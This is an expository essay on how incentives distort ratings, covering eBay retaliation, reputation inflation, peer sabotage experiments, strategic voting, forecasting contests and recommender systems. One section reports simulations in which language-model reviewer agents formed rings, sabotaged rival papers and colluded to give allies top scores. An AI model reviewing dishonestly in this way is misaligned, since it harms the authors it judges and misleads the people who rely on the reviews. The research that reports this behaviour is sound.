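People who rate each other have separate interests, unlike samples from one model, which share parameters and gain nothing from each other's failure. In the three-agent rating game, reciprocity pushed marks to the top of the scale and competition pushed them to the bottom. Real rating systems and experiments show both tendencies, though seldom in such a pure form.

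### Retaliation on eBay

Until spring 2007, the buyer and seller in an eBay transaction could each rate the other positive, neutral or negative. The site published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could respond to the first rating. Bolton and colleagues looked for signs of such responses in about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007.

About 70% of buyers and sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have done so in $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of transactions, but both did in 64%. The two ratings were also more strongly correlated when the seller rated second (0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). Bad transactions that annoyed both sides would not alone explain such a large difference. Sellers who left a negative rating did so a median of 0.8 days after a negative rating from the buyer, and 3 days after a positive one.

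Retaliation could hurt a buyer's reputation as a seller, because about 65% of traders had both bought and sold, and eBay combined the ratings from both roles into one score. Retaliation was rare, occurring in less than 1.2% of the transactions in which both sides left ratings. But an effective threat would also keep it rare, because a buyer who keeps quiet gives the seller nothing to retaliate against. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in 21% of eBay transactions. Yet in a sample from the American site, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn.

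In 2007 eBay let buyers add anonymous ratings from 1 to 5 on matters such as the accuracy of the description and the speed of delivery. Sellers saw only the averages. Among buyers whose detailed ratings averaged about 1, roughly 15% still gave the seller a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated with negative ratings against only 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of those who combined the lowest detailed ratings with a negative public one. However, detailed averages of 1 or 2 made up less than 2% of the total, so much of the estimated 21% must have been too mild to produce such low marks or have come from buyers who left no rating.

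Bolton and colleagues set up a laboratory market with 192 students to test whether reciprocity made ratings less useful. Sellers auctioned a good and then chose its quality, from 0 to 100%, so the researchers knew the actual quality behind every rating. One version copied eBay's open ratings. In another, buyers and sellers rated each other simultaneously. A third kept the open ratings but added a detailed rating of the seller that the seller could not see.

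Under open ratings, a seller with ten more positive than negative ratings had about a 50% chance of delivering quality of at least 90%, compared with about 80% in the other two versions. Traders realised 47% of the possible gains from trade under open ratings. The extra buyer rating raised these gains by 27%. Simultaneous rating raised them by 16%, which was not statistically significant. Simultaneous rating also reduced the share of trades after which sellers left ratings, from about 60% under open ratings to 34%. Some traders evidently rate others in the hope of a good rating in return, so a design that stops retaliation may also reduce the number of ratings.

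### Inflation without retaliation

Ratings can rise even when neither side can base its rating on the one it received. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. From the start, the platform had hidden both sides' ratings until both had rated or 14 days had passed. Between the beginning of 2007 and May 2016, the average rating that employers gave workers rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars out of 5, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Almost half of the increase in the average came in 2007. Average ratings also rose in the four other online marketplaces for which the researchers obtained data.

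To check whether the workers had simply got better, Filippas and colleagues needed another measure of what employers thought. The platform had also been asking employers privately whether they would hire the same worker again for a similar project, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who said "definitely not", 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Employers who were satisfied in private almost never gave bad public ratings, so carelessness cannot explain the difference.

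From June 2014, the private question used a scale from 0 to 10. Over the following months, private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose slightly.

The researchers also trained a program to predict star ratings from the words of early reviews, then applied it to later ones. The average public rating rose from 3.96 at the beginning of 2006 to 4.86 at the beginning of 2016. Judging by the words alone, it should have reached only 4.25. On this estimate, inflation accounts for

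$$\frac{4.86 - 4.25}{4.86 - 3.96} = 68\%$$

of the increase. Training the program on a larger set of later reviews gave 57%. Both figures may be too low, because written praise can inflate as well. A simpler comparison points the same way: employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

Fear of an angry worker could still play a part, since workers can complain in ways other than leaving a rating. A change in March 2015 helped to separate this fear from a reluctance to harm workers. The platform began to show each worker's average private score on their profile, but updated it only after every five new ratings, so workers couldn't easily trace a score to an employer. Bad private ratings could now hurt a worker's chances of getting jobs. Private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. The average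 gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the text widened by 0.13 points, only about 8% of a standard deviation, but it grew over time.

Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers do not want to damage a worker's prospects. They acknowledge another possibility, that workers started telling employers how much the private score now mattered, or offered to make up for bad work in exchange for a better score.

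### How kindness can inflate a scale

In the rating game, agents cared only about their own popularity and effort. Filippas and colleagues add a concern for the person being rated. In their model an employer gives a good or a bad mark and gets a benefit $b$ from telling the truth. A bad mark lowers the worker's next wage by $\Delta w$, and the employer feels a fraction $c$ of that loss. After bad work, the employer tells the truth only if

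$$b > c\,\Delta w$$

Suppose half of all workers do good work 80% of the time and the other half do so 20% of the time. A worker's wage equals employers' estimate, based on the last mark, of the probability that the worker's next job will be good. If marks are honest, the wage is 0.68 after a good mark and 0.32 after a bad one, so $\Delta w$ is 0.36. Let $b$ be 0.1 and let $c$ vary evenly between 0 and 1 across employers. After bad work, employers with $c$ above 0.28 prefer to lie.

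As more employers lie, good marks become weaker evidence of good work and the wage gap shrinks, so some employers go back to reporting honestly. The market settles where the gap is 0.23 and 43% of employers would report bad work. At that point 78% of workers get good marks, although only 50% of the work is good. If every employer felt at least 56% of the worker's loss, the market would settle with good marks for everyone.

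In the model, marks can rise quickly at first and then level off, as they did on the platform. The model is worse at capturing the idea that a given score becomes more harmful over time, which Filippas and colleagues consider central to inflation. It has only two marks, and the harm from a bad one falls as lying spreads. Capturing the rising harm would require a longer scale. Four stars were better than average in 2007 but far below average in 2016, so a kind employer who once gave them happily would later hesitate.

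### What a score still reveals when nearly everyone has five stars

In the example above, only good marks become less informative after inflation. With honest employers, a worker with a good mark has an 80% chance of being one of the better workers. After inflation, the chance is only 58%. A worker with a bad mark still has a 20% chance, because only honest employers give bad marks and they give them only for bad work. A buyer can therefore still learn something by ignoring praise and looking for complaints.

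Complaints become scarce, however. If we record only whether a rating is perfect, the most information it can carry is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is the share of perfect ratings. This is 0.91 bits when 33% are perfect, 0.61 at 85% and 0.08 at 99%. These are upper limits, since some of the variation between ratings has nothing to do with quality.

Collecting more ratings makes up for some of the loss. Suppose one worker gets five stars on 90% of jobs and another on 80%. After ten jobs each, the expected difference is one five-star rating, which could easily be luck. After 100 jobs each, it is ten, about twice its standard error. A platform with many ratings per worker can therefore distinguish people whose averages look almost identical, but a newcomer has to wait a long time to stand out.

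Ratings lose information when good and excellent work both get the top mark. Raising every score by the same amount would do no harm, because buyers could subtract the increase. Filippas and colleagues found that the share of variation in ratings not explained by which worker did the job rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016. Reading this as a loss of information assumes that workers' abilities continued to differ about as much as before. The share can also rise if the typical worker completes more jobs per quarter, because a separate average for each worker fits even pure noise quite well when each has only two ratings. The researchers obtained similar results when they required more jobs per worker, which makes this less of a concern.

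Ratings of businesses and products seem less inflated. Filippas and colleagues note that scores on Yelp and Amazon are more spread out, and suggest that people feel less guilty about harming a restaurant or a product than about harming a person they have dealt with. If they are right, inflation should be worst where the rating matters most to an identifiable individual.

### Envelopes and art exhibitions

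When raters compete with the people they rate, the same attention to consequences can push marks down. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) reports an experiment in which 160 students did a task whose output was easy to count but whose quality was harder to judge. In groups of eight, they spent 30 minutes printing letters, putting them in envelopes and addressing the envelopes by hand. Each student then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated the quality of one from each pile on a scale from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. Afterwards, a US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the result counted and rated all the envelopes, which gave the researchers something close to ground truth.

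Under piece rates, students earned one dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournaments, the most productive student in each group also got a \$25 bonus. One tournament used only the supervisor's assessment. In the other, the organisers averaged the assessments of the supervisor and the seven peers, so a student could improve their chance of the bonus by giving rivals low marks.

| | Envelopes made | Adjusted for quality, by letter carrier | Adjusted for quality, by peers |
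|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, supervisor's assessment only | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, peers' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

Peers were slightly generous under piece rates, where generosity cost them nothing. In a tournament where their marks could decide who got the bonus, they credited each other with two fewer envelopes than the letter carrier did. In another tournament, where their marks had no effect on pay, they still marked each other down by almost one envelope. Carpenter and colleagues interpret this second result as an emotional response to competition, and estimate that it could explain 47% of the sabotage in the first tournament. That figure is uncertain because the evidence for marking down without an incentive was weak ($p = 0.09$).

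Students mostly preferred to lower the quality marks, which are a matter of judgement. They rated a rival's quality about 0.19 too low on average, even when the rival had made as many envelopes as they had. They systematically undercounted envelopes only for rivals who had made more than they had. A rival four envelopes ahead would get credit for a lead of about three. This makes sense in a contest with one prize, where students have a reason to hold back the people who might win.

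The students also worked less when peers could mark them down. Only 60% expected an accurate count in that tournament, compared with 89% across the whole experiment. Once Carpenter and colleagues took these expectations into account, the drop in quality-adjusted output disappeared. Students who expected sabotage seem to have seen less point in working hard. But the researchers asked about expectations only at the end of the session, after students had seen the piles and judged each other, so the answers may not exactly match what students expected while working.

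A second experiment used creative work, which can't be scored by a simple count. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016), participants created works and reviewed those of others to decide which would go on show. One of the researchers, writing in The Conversation (*Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*), describes the game as a simplified version of scientific publishing and says it had 144 participants. Competition made the works more innovative and diverse, but it also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. According to Times Higher Education, participants marked down rivals to improve their own chances, and more works were rejected without any gain in the quality of those shown.

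The reviewers seem to have treated some works more unfairly than others, which makes their scores noisy and would explain the lower agreement. If every reviewer had given every rival zero, they would have agreed perfectly.

*Sabotage in Tournaments*, another laboratory study, found more sabotage when the gap between winners' and losers' pay was larger. It found less when the instructions used the word "sabotage", although the payoffs were the same. The results support both the economic prediction and the view that people care how their behaviour looks.

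### Honesty against the incentive

In the envelope tournament where peers' marks counted, giving zero to all seven rivals was the best way to win the bonus. Only nine of the roughly 280 peer assessments in that treatment reduced a rival's count to zero. Peers' average assessment was 21% below the letter carrier's, whereas purely selfish peers would have put it 100% below. Most students who could have lied on a large scale either told the truth or lied moderately.

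Some employers on the labour platform did give bad ratings publicly. Among those who would "definitely not" hire the worker again, the most common public rating was one star, given by 29%. Rating was optional, yet about 82% of employers did it. In the laboratory version of eBay, leaving a rating cost a small amount of money and brought a purely selfish buyer no return in the final rounds. If everyone had been selfish and had expected others to be, nobody would have left any ratings, but buyers left them after about 80% of trades. Filippas and colleagues also cite a review of 90 earlier studies by Johannes Abeler and others, which found a widespread preference for telling the truth, even in games that people play only once.

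So a degenerate equilibrium is a poor forecast of what a group of people will do in half an hour, but it may be a better guide to how their behaviour will shift over several years. On the labour platform, employers who gave their first rating in later years gave higher marks than earlier first-time raters had, so the rise did not depend on individuals slowly becoming more lenient. Newcomers could see what marks others gave and what effect a low mark would have.

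Honest raters may also find it harder to stay honest as others inflate their ratings. An employer who thinks decent work deserves four stars does the worker no harm when the average is 3.7, but when the average is 4.85, the same rating puts the worker near the bottom. An employer who raises the rating to protect the worker may think of it as using the scale correctly. This makes rising marks harder to resist than deliberate sabotage, which most people recognise as unfair. The available evidence fits that difference. Top marks came to dominate a marketplace over nine years, while experiments on rivals found partial and selective marking down. However, none of these studies tracked competitors' marks over a comparable period, so competition might also have stronger effects over time than a single session can show.

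### Extreme ballots that still depend on preferences

Strategic voters under score voting also push their marks to the ends of the scale, which runs from 0 to 1. A voter who values a win by A at 1, by B at 0.6 and by C at 0 would give the candidates exactly those scores on an honest ballot.

A ballot matters only if it changes who wins. In a large election, the probability that it changes the result between two candidates is roughly proportional to the difference between the scores it gives them. If all three possible ties are equally likely, the voter's expected benefit is proportional to

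$$1\,(s_A - s_C) + 0.4\,(s_A - s_B) + 0.6\,(s_B - s_C) = 1.4\,s_A + 0.2\,s_B - 1.6\,s_C$$

where $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_C$ are the scores on the ballot. The numbers in front of the brackets are the differences in value between the candidates. Each score enters as a straight line, so the voter should push it to one end. The best ballot gives 1 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C, which is worth 1.6, compared with 1.52 for the honest ballot.

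If a tie between A and B is three times as likely as either of the other ties, the weight on $s_B$ becomes $-0.6$. The voter should then give B a 0, because a higher score for B would mostly hurt A. A score of 0.6 is never the best choice, but whether B should get 1 or 0 depends on the voter's preferences and how likely each tie is.

The same calculation for an electorate of 100 shows what we can learn from these ballots. Each ballot lists the scores for A, B and C in that order.

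| Voters | Honest ballot | Best ballot if all ties are equally likely | Best ballot if A and B are most likely to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 35 | 0, 0.3, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 20 | 0, 1, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **Totals** | **45, 57.5, 39** | **45, 65, 35** | **45, 55, 35** |

B wins and the candidates finish in the same order in every case. In the last column, the totals for A and B also show exactly how many voters prefer each of them to the other. The ballots no longer show how strongly people feel about their middle choice.

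Extreme ballots remain useful because voters care which of the other candidates wins. If the candidates were the only voters and each cared only about winning, they would all give their rivals zero, as in the rating game.

### Language models that rate each other

Recent experiments suggest that the marks language models give depend heavily on whether they have anything to gain. Margalit and colleagues asked twelve models to judge each other, with no reward for a high score. On 420 questions that the models wrote themselves, most rated their own answers higher than their peers did. The model whose answer always appeared first scored 0.39 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, than when the order was random. These biases do not amount to inflation or sabotage. The correlation between two judges' marks averaged 0.61, which would be impossible if the models gave everyone the same mark.

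In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models debated in groups of four, voted on which had made the worst proposal, and faced elimination. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. In most debates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 went out first and xAI's Grok 4 second, which matches their order on LMArena, a public leaderboard. A model trying to remove its strongest rivals would have voted against o3 or Gemini, so the votes look more like judgements of quality. But a model voting only to survive might also vote against whichever one seemed likely to lose anyway.

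*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of sabotage. It simulated a machine-learning conference in which 50 language-model agents wrote papers and reviewed each other's for ten rounds. The papers with the highest average scores were accepted, so reviewers competed with the authors they judged. Two groups of five agents formed rings. Each reviewer could report its honest score or, for a rival's paper, a score two levels lower, such as a 3 instead of a 6. Ring members could also give an ally's paper the top score of 10. Any dishonest review carried a 1% risk of an audit, followed by a two-round ban on submitting papers.

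These are the shares of chances to sabotage that the agents took:

| Model and rules | Ring members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fixed limit on submissions | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, limit rises with past scores | 80% | 20% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, fixed limit on submissions | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, limit rises with past scores | 32% | 11% |

Reviewers outside the rings were honest most of the time. Ring members gave their allies the top score in at least 83% of cases, and sabotaged outsiders much more often than other reviewers did. The payoffs partly explain the difference. As in the rating game, a lone rater in a large group gains little by harming one rival. When a reviewer gets a rival's paper rejected, its place goes to another rejected paper, which the reviewer cannot choose. If 100 rejected papers are equally likely to get the place and two of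 them are the reviewer's own, the reviewer gains 0.02 acceptances on average. A ring of five with two such papers each gains 0.10, at the same risk of an audit.

But the payoffs do not fully explain the sabotage. When Li and colleagues told ring members to count only their own papers, the DeepSeek members still sabotaged outsiders in 39% of cases and the Qwen members in 26%. Ring membership had no such effect on a simple program that maximised its own expected acceptances. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language models favouring their own group, a tendency other studies have also found. The prompts explicitly offered sabotage as an option, so the experiment does not show whether the models would have thought of it themselves. Describing a ring may also have encouraged them to act like conspirators.

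Giving allies high marks (collusion) and giving rivals low marks (sabotage) do different damage. Li and colleagues compared the two in larger simulations with simple programs as agents, using the same number of dishonest reviews for each. Collusion changed about six times as much of the list of accepted papers as sabotage did, but it barely affected the overall correlation between scores and quality, which sabotage lowered by 0.20. Someone who checked only this correlation would therefore miss the collusion.

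How much a ring can achieve also depends on who reviews what. With 10,000 reviewers and four random reviewers per paper, a member of a 20-agent ring has less than a 1% chance of getting an ally as a reviewer. If allies can ask to review the paper and the conference grants just 10% of these requests, the chance that at least one of the 19 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{19} = 86\%$$

and adding more reviewers to the pool does not reduce it.

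## Winner-takes-all rankings and all-or-nothing positions

When a forecasting tournament awards a prize only for the best score, contestants have a reason to report something other than what they believe. This is true even though real events determine everyone's score, so contestants cannot improve their chances by marking down rivals, as conference reviewers can.

### One event and one prize

Suppose $n$ forecasters all believe that an event has a probability of 0.7. Each submits a forecast, and the organiser calculates its Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The lowest score wins the prize, and a random draw breaks ties.

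The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 and only wants a low score should say 0.7. The expected score is then $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, compared with 0.3 for saying 1.

But with a winner-takes-all prize, honest forecasting is not an equilibrium. If all $n$ forecasters honestly say 0.7, each wins with probability $1/n$. One who says 1 instead wins alone whenever the event happens, which has probability 0.7. This raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70% with two contestants, and from 1% to 70% with 100.

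Saying 0.71 would work equally well against honest rivals, but then somebody else could say 0.72, and so on up to 1. If everyone says 1, each again wins with probability $1/n$, and a contestant who switches to 0 wins alone if the event doesn't happen. The chance of that is 30%, which is less than $1/n$ in a group of two or three, so everyone in such a group can settle on 1. A reader then learns from their forecasts only that they consider the event likely. With four or more contestants, any one of them gains by switching to 0.

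When ten forecasters compete to be closest on an event with a 70% chance of happening, there is an equilibrium in which seven say 1 and three say 0. Each then has the same chance of winning, since $0.7/7 = 0.3/3 = 0.1$. Switching from 1 to 0 would lower a forecaster's chance to $0.3/4 = 0.075$, and switching from 0 to 1 would lower it to $0.7/8 = 0.0875$. An honest forecast of 0.7 would never win, because the forecasters who said 1 are closer if the event happens, and those who said 0 are closer if it doesn't.

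### Why a large field takes extreme positions

Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, show that the same reasoning applies to many kinds of competition. In their model, $n$ players each choose a position, and a distribution $Q$ describes where the targets are. Each target goes to the closest player, or in equal shares to all the players who tie for closest. The utility of player $i$ is

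$$u_i = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{i \text{ is among the closest players to } y\}}{\text{number of closest players to } y}\right]$$

In a forecasting contest, the targets are the possible outcomes and $Q$ gives their probabilities. In a town, the players might be shops and the targets might be customers, who go to the nearest shop. The model also covers election candidates who choose a political position to attract the voters closest to it.

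Every target has a position that suits it best. For the single event, these positions are 0 and 1. Let $P(x)$ be the share of targets that position $x$ suits best, and let $p_0$ be the smallest nonzero share, which is 0.3 in the example. Frongillo and colleagues call an equilibrium extreme if every player occupies a position that is best for some target. They assume finitely many such positions and prove that every equilibrium without randomisation is extreme when $n > 1/p_0$.

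1. The players' utilities always add up to 1, so at least one player gets $1/n$ or less.
2. If one of the best positions were empty, this player could move there and get at least $p_0$, which is more than $1/n$. In equilibrium, therefore, none of them is empty.
3. When all the best positions have someone on them, a player anywhere else is closest to no target and gets nothing. That player would gain by moving to one of the best positions.

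If $k(x)$ players share position $x$, each gets $P(x)/k(x)$. Players have a reason to leave overcrowded positions until these amounts are almost equal, which brings the share of players at each position, $k(x)/n$, close to $P(x)$. An equilibrium of this kind always exists when $n$ is at least $2/p_0$, which in the example means at least seven forecasters. In slightly smaller groups, players may keep moving in response to one another without settling.

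Contestants who cannot agree on who should say 0 may choose at random. Suppose that all of them use the same probabilities, and let $\sigma(x)$ be the probability of choosing position $x$. Frongillo and colleagues prove that in a large enough group, any such equilibrium is extreme and satisfies

$$|\sigma(x) - P(x)| \leq \frac{1}{n}$$

For an event with a probability of 0.7, the proof requires about 130 forecasters. With 200, each forecaster reports 1 with a probability between 0.695 and 0.705.

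The single event also allows an exact solution. If $p$ is the probability of the event and $\sigma$ the probability of saying 1, then

$$p = \frac{\sigma - \sigma^n}{1 - \sigma^n - (1-\sigma)^n}$$

When $p$ is 0.7, $\sigma$ is about 0.80 for five forecasters, 0.71 for ten and 0.70 for 100. Forecasters in small groups favour the likelier outcome more than its probability warrants, but less so as the group grows. According to Frongillo and colleagues, David Laster and others had found in 1999 the large-group pattern for a single event, by assuming infinitely many forecasters.

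### What the organiser can still learn

In the group of ten, nobody says 0.7, but the forecasts average exactly 0.7. That average has an expected Brier score of 0.21, the same as an honest forecast. The individual forecasts have an average expected score of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, which is twice as bad.

An organiser who looks only at the winning entry learns almost nothing about the event's probability. The winner forecast the actual outcome with certainty, as did everyone else who chose that side. The winner was lucky in the choice of side and in the draw that broke the tie, but may look skilled. Frongillo and colleagues point out that extreme forecasts don't have to come from lazy or ignorant contestants. A contestant may have studied the event carefully, concluded that its probability was 0.7, and then picked 0 or 1 at random, with 1 having a 70% chance.

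Rank utility led to uniform marks in the rating game, but here it splits the contestants, because each additional contestant who says 1 makes saying 1 less valuable. Competition for rank can therefore produce variety when players who make the same choice have to share the reward.

The result assumes that all contestants hold the same belief and that there are many contestants relative to the number of possible outcomes. Ten yes-or-no events have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations of outcomes, so $p_0$ is at most 1/1,024, and the guarantee of an equilibrium without randomisation needs at least 2,048 contestants. For twenty events it needs more than two million. Frongillo and colleagues suspect that with fewer contestants, less extreme forecasts can be worthwhile because each may be the closest forecast for several similar outcomes.

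### Milder competition and longer contests

Many forecasters care about their score as well as their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who receive a proper score but also want to beat a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

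A simple case illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ and wants a low Brier score, but also gets a bonus worth $b$ for beating one rival. The forecaster has no idea what the rival will say, and treats every forecast from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A forecast of $x$ then wins with probability $x$ if the event happens and $1 - x$ if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected utility is

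$$b\,[px + (1-p)(1-x)] - [p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2]$$

and the best forecast is

$$x = p + b\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

unless this falls outside the scale. With a bonus of 0.5 and a belief of 0.7, the forecaster says 0.8. A belief of exactly 0.5 leads to no exaggeration.

Events with a forecast of 80% happen only 70% of the time, so someone who takes these forecasts at face value will think the forecaster is overconfident, although the underlying beliefs are accurate. But a reader who knows the bonus can reverse the formula and recover the belief of 0.7 from the forecast of 0.8. Lichtendahl and Winkler likewise show that a decision maker who adjusts properly for competition can remain well calibrated. In this example, however, everyone with a belief above 0.83 forecasts 1, so a reader cannot distinguish a belief of 0.85 from one of 0.99, even by adjusting for the bonus.

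*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best forecaster in a contest can have a reason to report more moderate probabilities than they believe, however many events there are. This contradicts the common belief that honest forecasting becomes the best strategy when there are many events, because luck matters less.

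Suppose an expert enters a contest to forecast 100 independent events, knowing that each has a probability of 0.7 and that the only rival will say 0.5 every time. If the expert says 0.7, each event that happens adds $0.25 - 0.09 = 0.16$ to the expert's lead, and each one that doesn't happen subtracts $0.49 - 0.25 = 0.24$. The expert needs at least 61 events to happen to win. If the expert says 0.6, the amounts are 0.09 and 0.11, so 56 events are enough. The more moderate forecast raises the chance of winning from about 98% to 99.9%.

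Favourites can thus benefit from staying close to a weaker rival, while members of a large, equally informed group benefit from standing apart. But Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be approximately truthful if they are uncertain enough about the outcomes and about which of them is better, which they think may happen in practice. Organisers can also restore the incentive for honesty by using certain other rules to award the prize.

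### When creators all make the same thing

A platform that pays creators for views sets up a similar competition. Creators choose what to make, and each viewer goes to the most suitable item. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform with many sports fans and a few travel enthusiasts, where every creator may end up posting about sports.

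Suppose 80 sports fans and 20 travel enthusiasts each watch one video on their own topic, if there is one. If three creators all cover sports, each gets 26.7 views on average. A creator who switched to travel would get only 20, so nobody switches and the travel enthusiasts have nothing to watch. If five creators all cover sports, each averages 16 views, so one would gain by switching. With ten creators, eight cover sports and two cover travel, and each averages ten views. More competition increases variety here for the same reason that it splits forecasters between 0 and 1.

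Creators may also choose between a bland video for everyone and an excellent one for a few. Suppose four creators serve 100 viewers in five groups of 20. A bland video gives every viewer a satisfaction of 0.1, while an excellent one gives viewers in one group a satisfaction of 1 and everyone else 0. Each viewer watches the available video they like most. The platform can pay creators for exposure (the number of views) or engagement (views multiplied by satisfaction).

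| Payment | Each creator's pay if all four are bland | Pay for one who switches to an excellent video |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 25 | 20 |
| Engagement | 2.5 | 20 |

Under exposure pay, all four creators can stay bland, which gives the viewers a total satisfaction of 10. If each creator served a different group, the total would be 80. The price of anarchy is the ratio between the best possible total and the worst equilibrium total. In this example it is at least 8 under exposure pay, and it would grow without limit if the bland video became less and less satisfying.

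Yao and colleagues prove that this can happen when viewers see only one recommendation, or almost always choose the recommendation that suits them best. Under engagement pay, by contrast, the price of anarchy in their model is always below 2. It falls slowly towards 1 as the platform shows each viewer more recommendations, if viewers choose with some randomness. In their simulations with bland and specialised content, exposure pay consistently did worse than engagement pay.

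Paying creators for engagement limits the harm from uniform content but does not always prevent it. In that example, three creators would still all cover sports, because viewers watch only videos that fully satisfy them, and total satisfaction would be 80 out of a possible 100. The guarantee also requires engagement to measure what viewers value. Yao and colleagues leave open what happens when engagement and value are related but don't match, which seems more realistic for measures such as viewing time.

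### When creators specialise

Creators can also combine topics and decide how much to spend on quality. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) represents each item as a vector, a list of numbers such as its amounts of comedy and drama. A viewer's tastes form a similar vector, and the item's value to the viewer is the sum of the products of matching entries. The direction of an item's vector is its genre, and the vector's length is its quality. The cost of producing an item is its quality raised to a power $\beta$ of at least 1.

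Take one viewer who cares only about comedy and another who cares only about drama. A pure comedy that gives the first viewer a value of $v$ costs $v^\beta$. A mixture that gives both viewers $v$ has length $\sqrt{2}\,v$, so it costs

$$(\sqrt{2}\,v)^\beta = 2^{\beta/2}\,v^\beta$$

The mixture has twice the potential audience. It costs 1.4 times as much when $\beta = 1$, twice as much when $\beta = 2$ and four times as much when $\beta = 4$. Mixing therefore costs less per potential viewer than specialising when $\beta$ is below 2, and more when $\beta$ is above 2.

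Similar tastes make mixing easier. For two equally large groups whose tastes differ by an angle $\theta$, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with a single genre exists exactly when

$$\beta \leq \frac{2}{1 - \cos\theta}$$

The limit is 2 when tastes are at right angles, 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees. If the groups want exactly the same thing, creators never need to specialise. Specialisation also depends on how the costs of different attributes combine. If an item's cost depends only on its strongest attribute, adding drama to a comedy costs nothing extra until drama becomes the stronger attribute, and a single-genre equilibrium exists for any tastes, however large $\beta$ is.

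The number of creators does not affect this threshold, unlike in the sports and travel example. More competitors leave each creator with a smaller expected audience, so creators spend less on quality. But a mixture that serves both viewers still costs $2^{\beta/2}$ times as much as a pure comedy of the same value, whatever that value is.

The single genre in this model is the mixture that maximises the product of all the viewers' values, so every viewer gets some value from it, which might not be true of a platform full of sports videos. Creators choose different levels of quality, and on average they spend everything they earn on production. Competition for exposure can therefore make content uniform in genre while increasing effort. When creators specialise, they compete less directly and can make a profit.

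In these models, whether content becomes uniform depends on production costs, viewers' tastes and, in the simplest example, the number of creators. A platform would need to measure these to predict what its creators will do. The models also assume that the platform knows what each viewer likes and that creators respond well to incentives.

### Copying whoever is ahead

Real creators may not know the costs and tastes that determine their best strategy, but they can see who ranks highest. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Raifer and others that web publishers gradually change their documents to resemble those that previously ranked highest.

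Livan (2019), in *Don't follow the leader*, simulated what happens when a whole population does this. In the main simulations, 200 agents choose among 1,000 actions for 500 rounds. Action $j$ has a potential payoff $\pi_j$, and agent $i$ can obtain a fraction $\alpha_{ij}$ of it, so the agent's payoff is

$$P_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

Both numbers are random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. In academia, $\pi_j$ could be the potential impact of a research field and $\alpha_{ij}$ a researcher's talent for it.

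The agents start with random actions, and their accumulated payoffs determine their ranks. An agent repeats its last action with a probability equal to the payoff it just received. Otherwise, with probability $q$, it copies what a randomly chosen higher-ranked agent did in the previous round, and with probability $1 - q$ it picks an action at random.

With $q = 0.1$, the ten agents that finished at the top kept changing actions in no clear pattern. With $q = 0.9$, they quickly settled on the same action, and even the lowest-ranked agents kept returning to it. As $q$ approached 1, the number of different actions in use fell almost to its minimum.

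Copying raised total payoffs until $q$ reached about 0.9. This makes sense because a random action yields 0.25 on average, while an action with a potential near 1 yields about 0.5 for the average agent. But inequality also rose steadily, and at high values of $q$ the poorest tenth of agents earned less than they had with less copying.

The leaders' action is a bad fit for some agents. Suppose its potential is 0.95 and an agent can obtain only 20% of that, for a payoff of 0.19. The same agent might get 0.45 from an action with lower potential that it performs very well. It abandons the leaders' action in 81% of rounds, but with $q = 0.9$ it will probably return to that action by copying another agent.

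The ranking also became less informative about ability. Livan compared agents' ranks with the highest payoff each could have obtained from any single action. The correlation peaked when $q$ was around 0.3 and declined at higher values. When agents mostly copied, the ranking eventually stopped changing, leaving early winners at the top.

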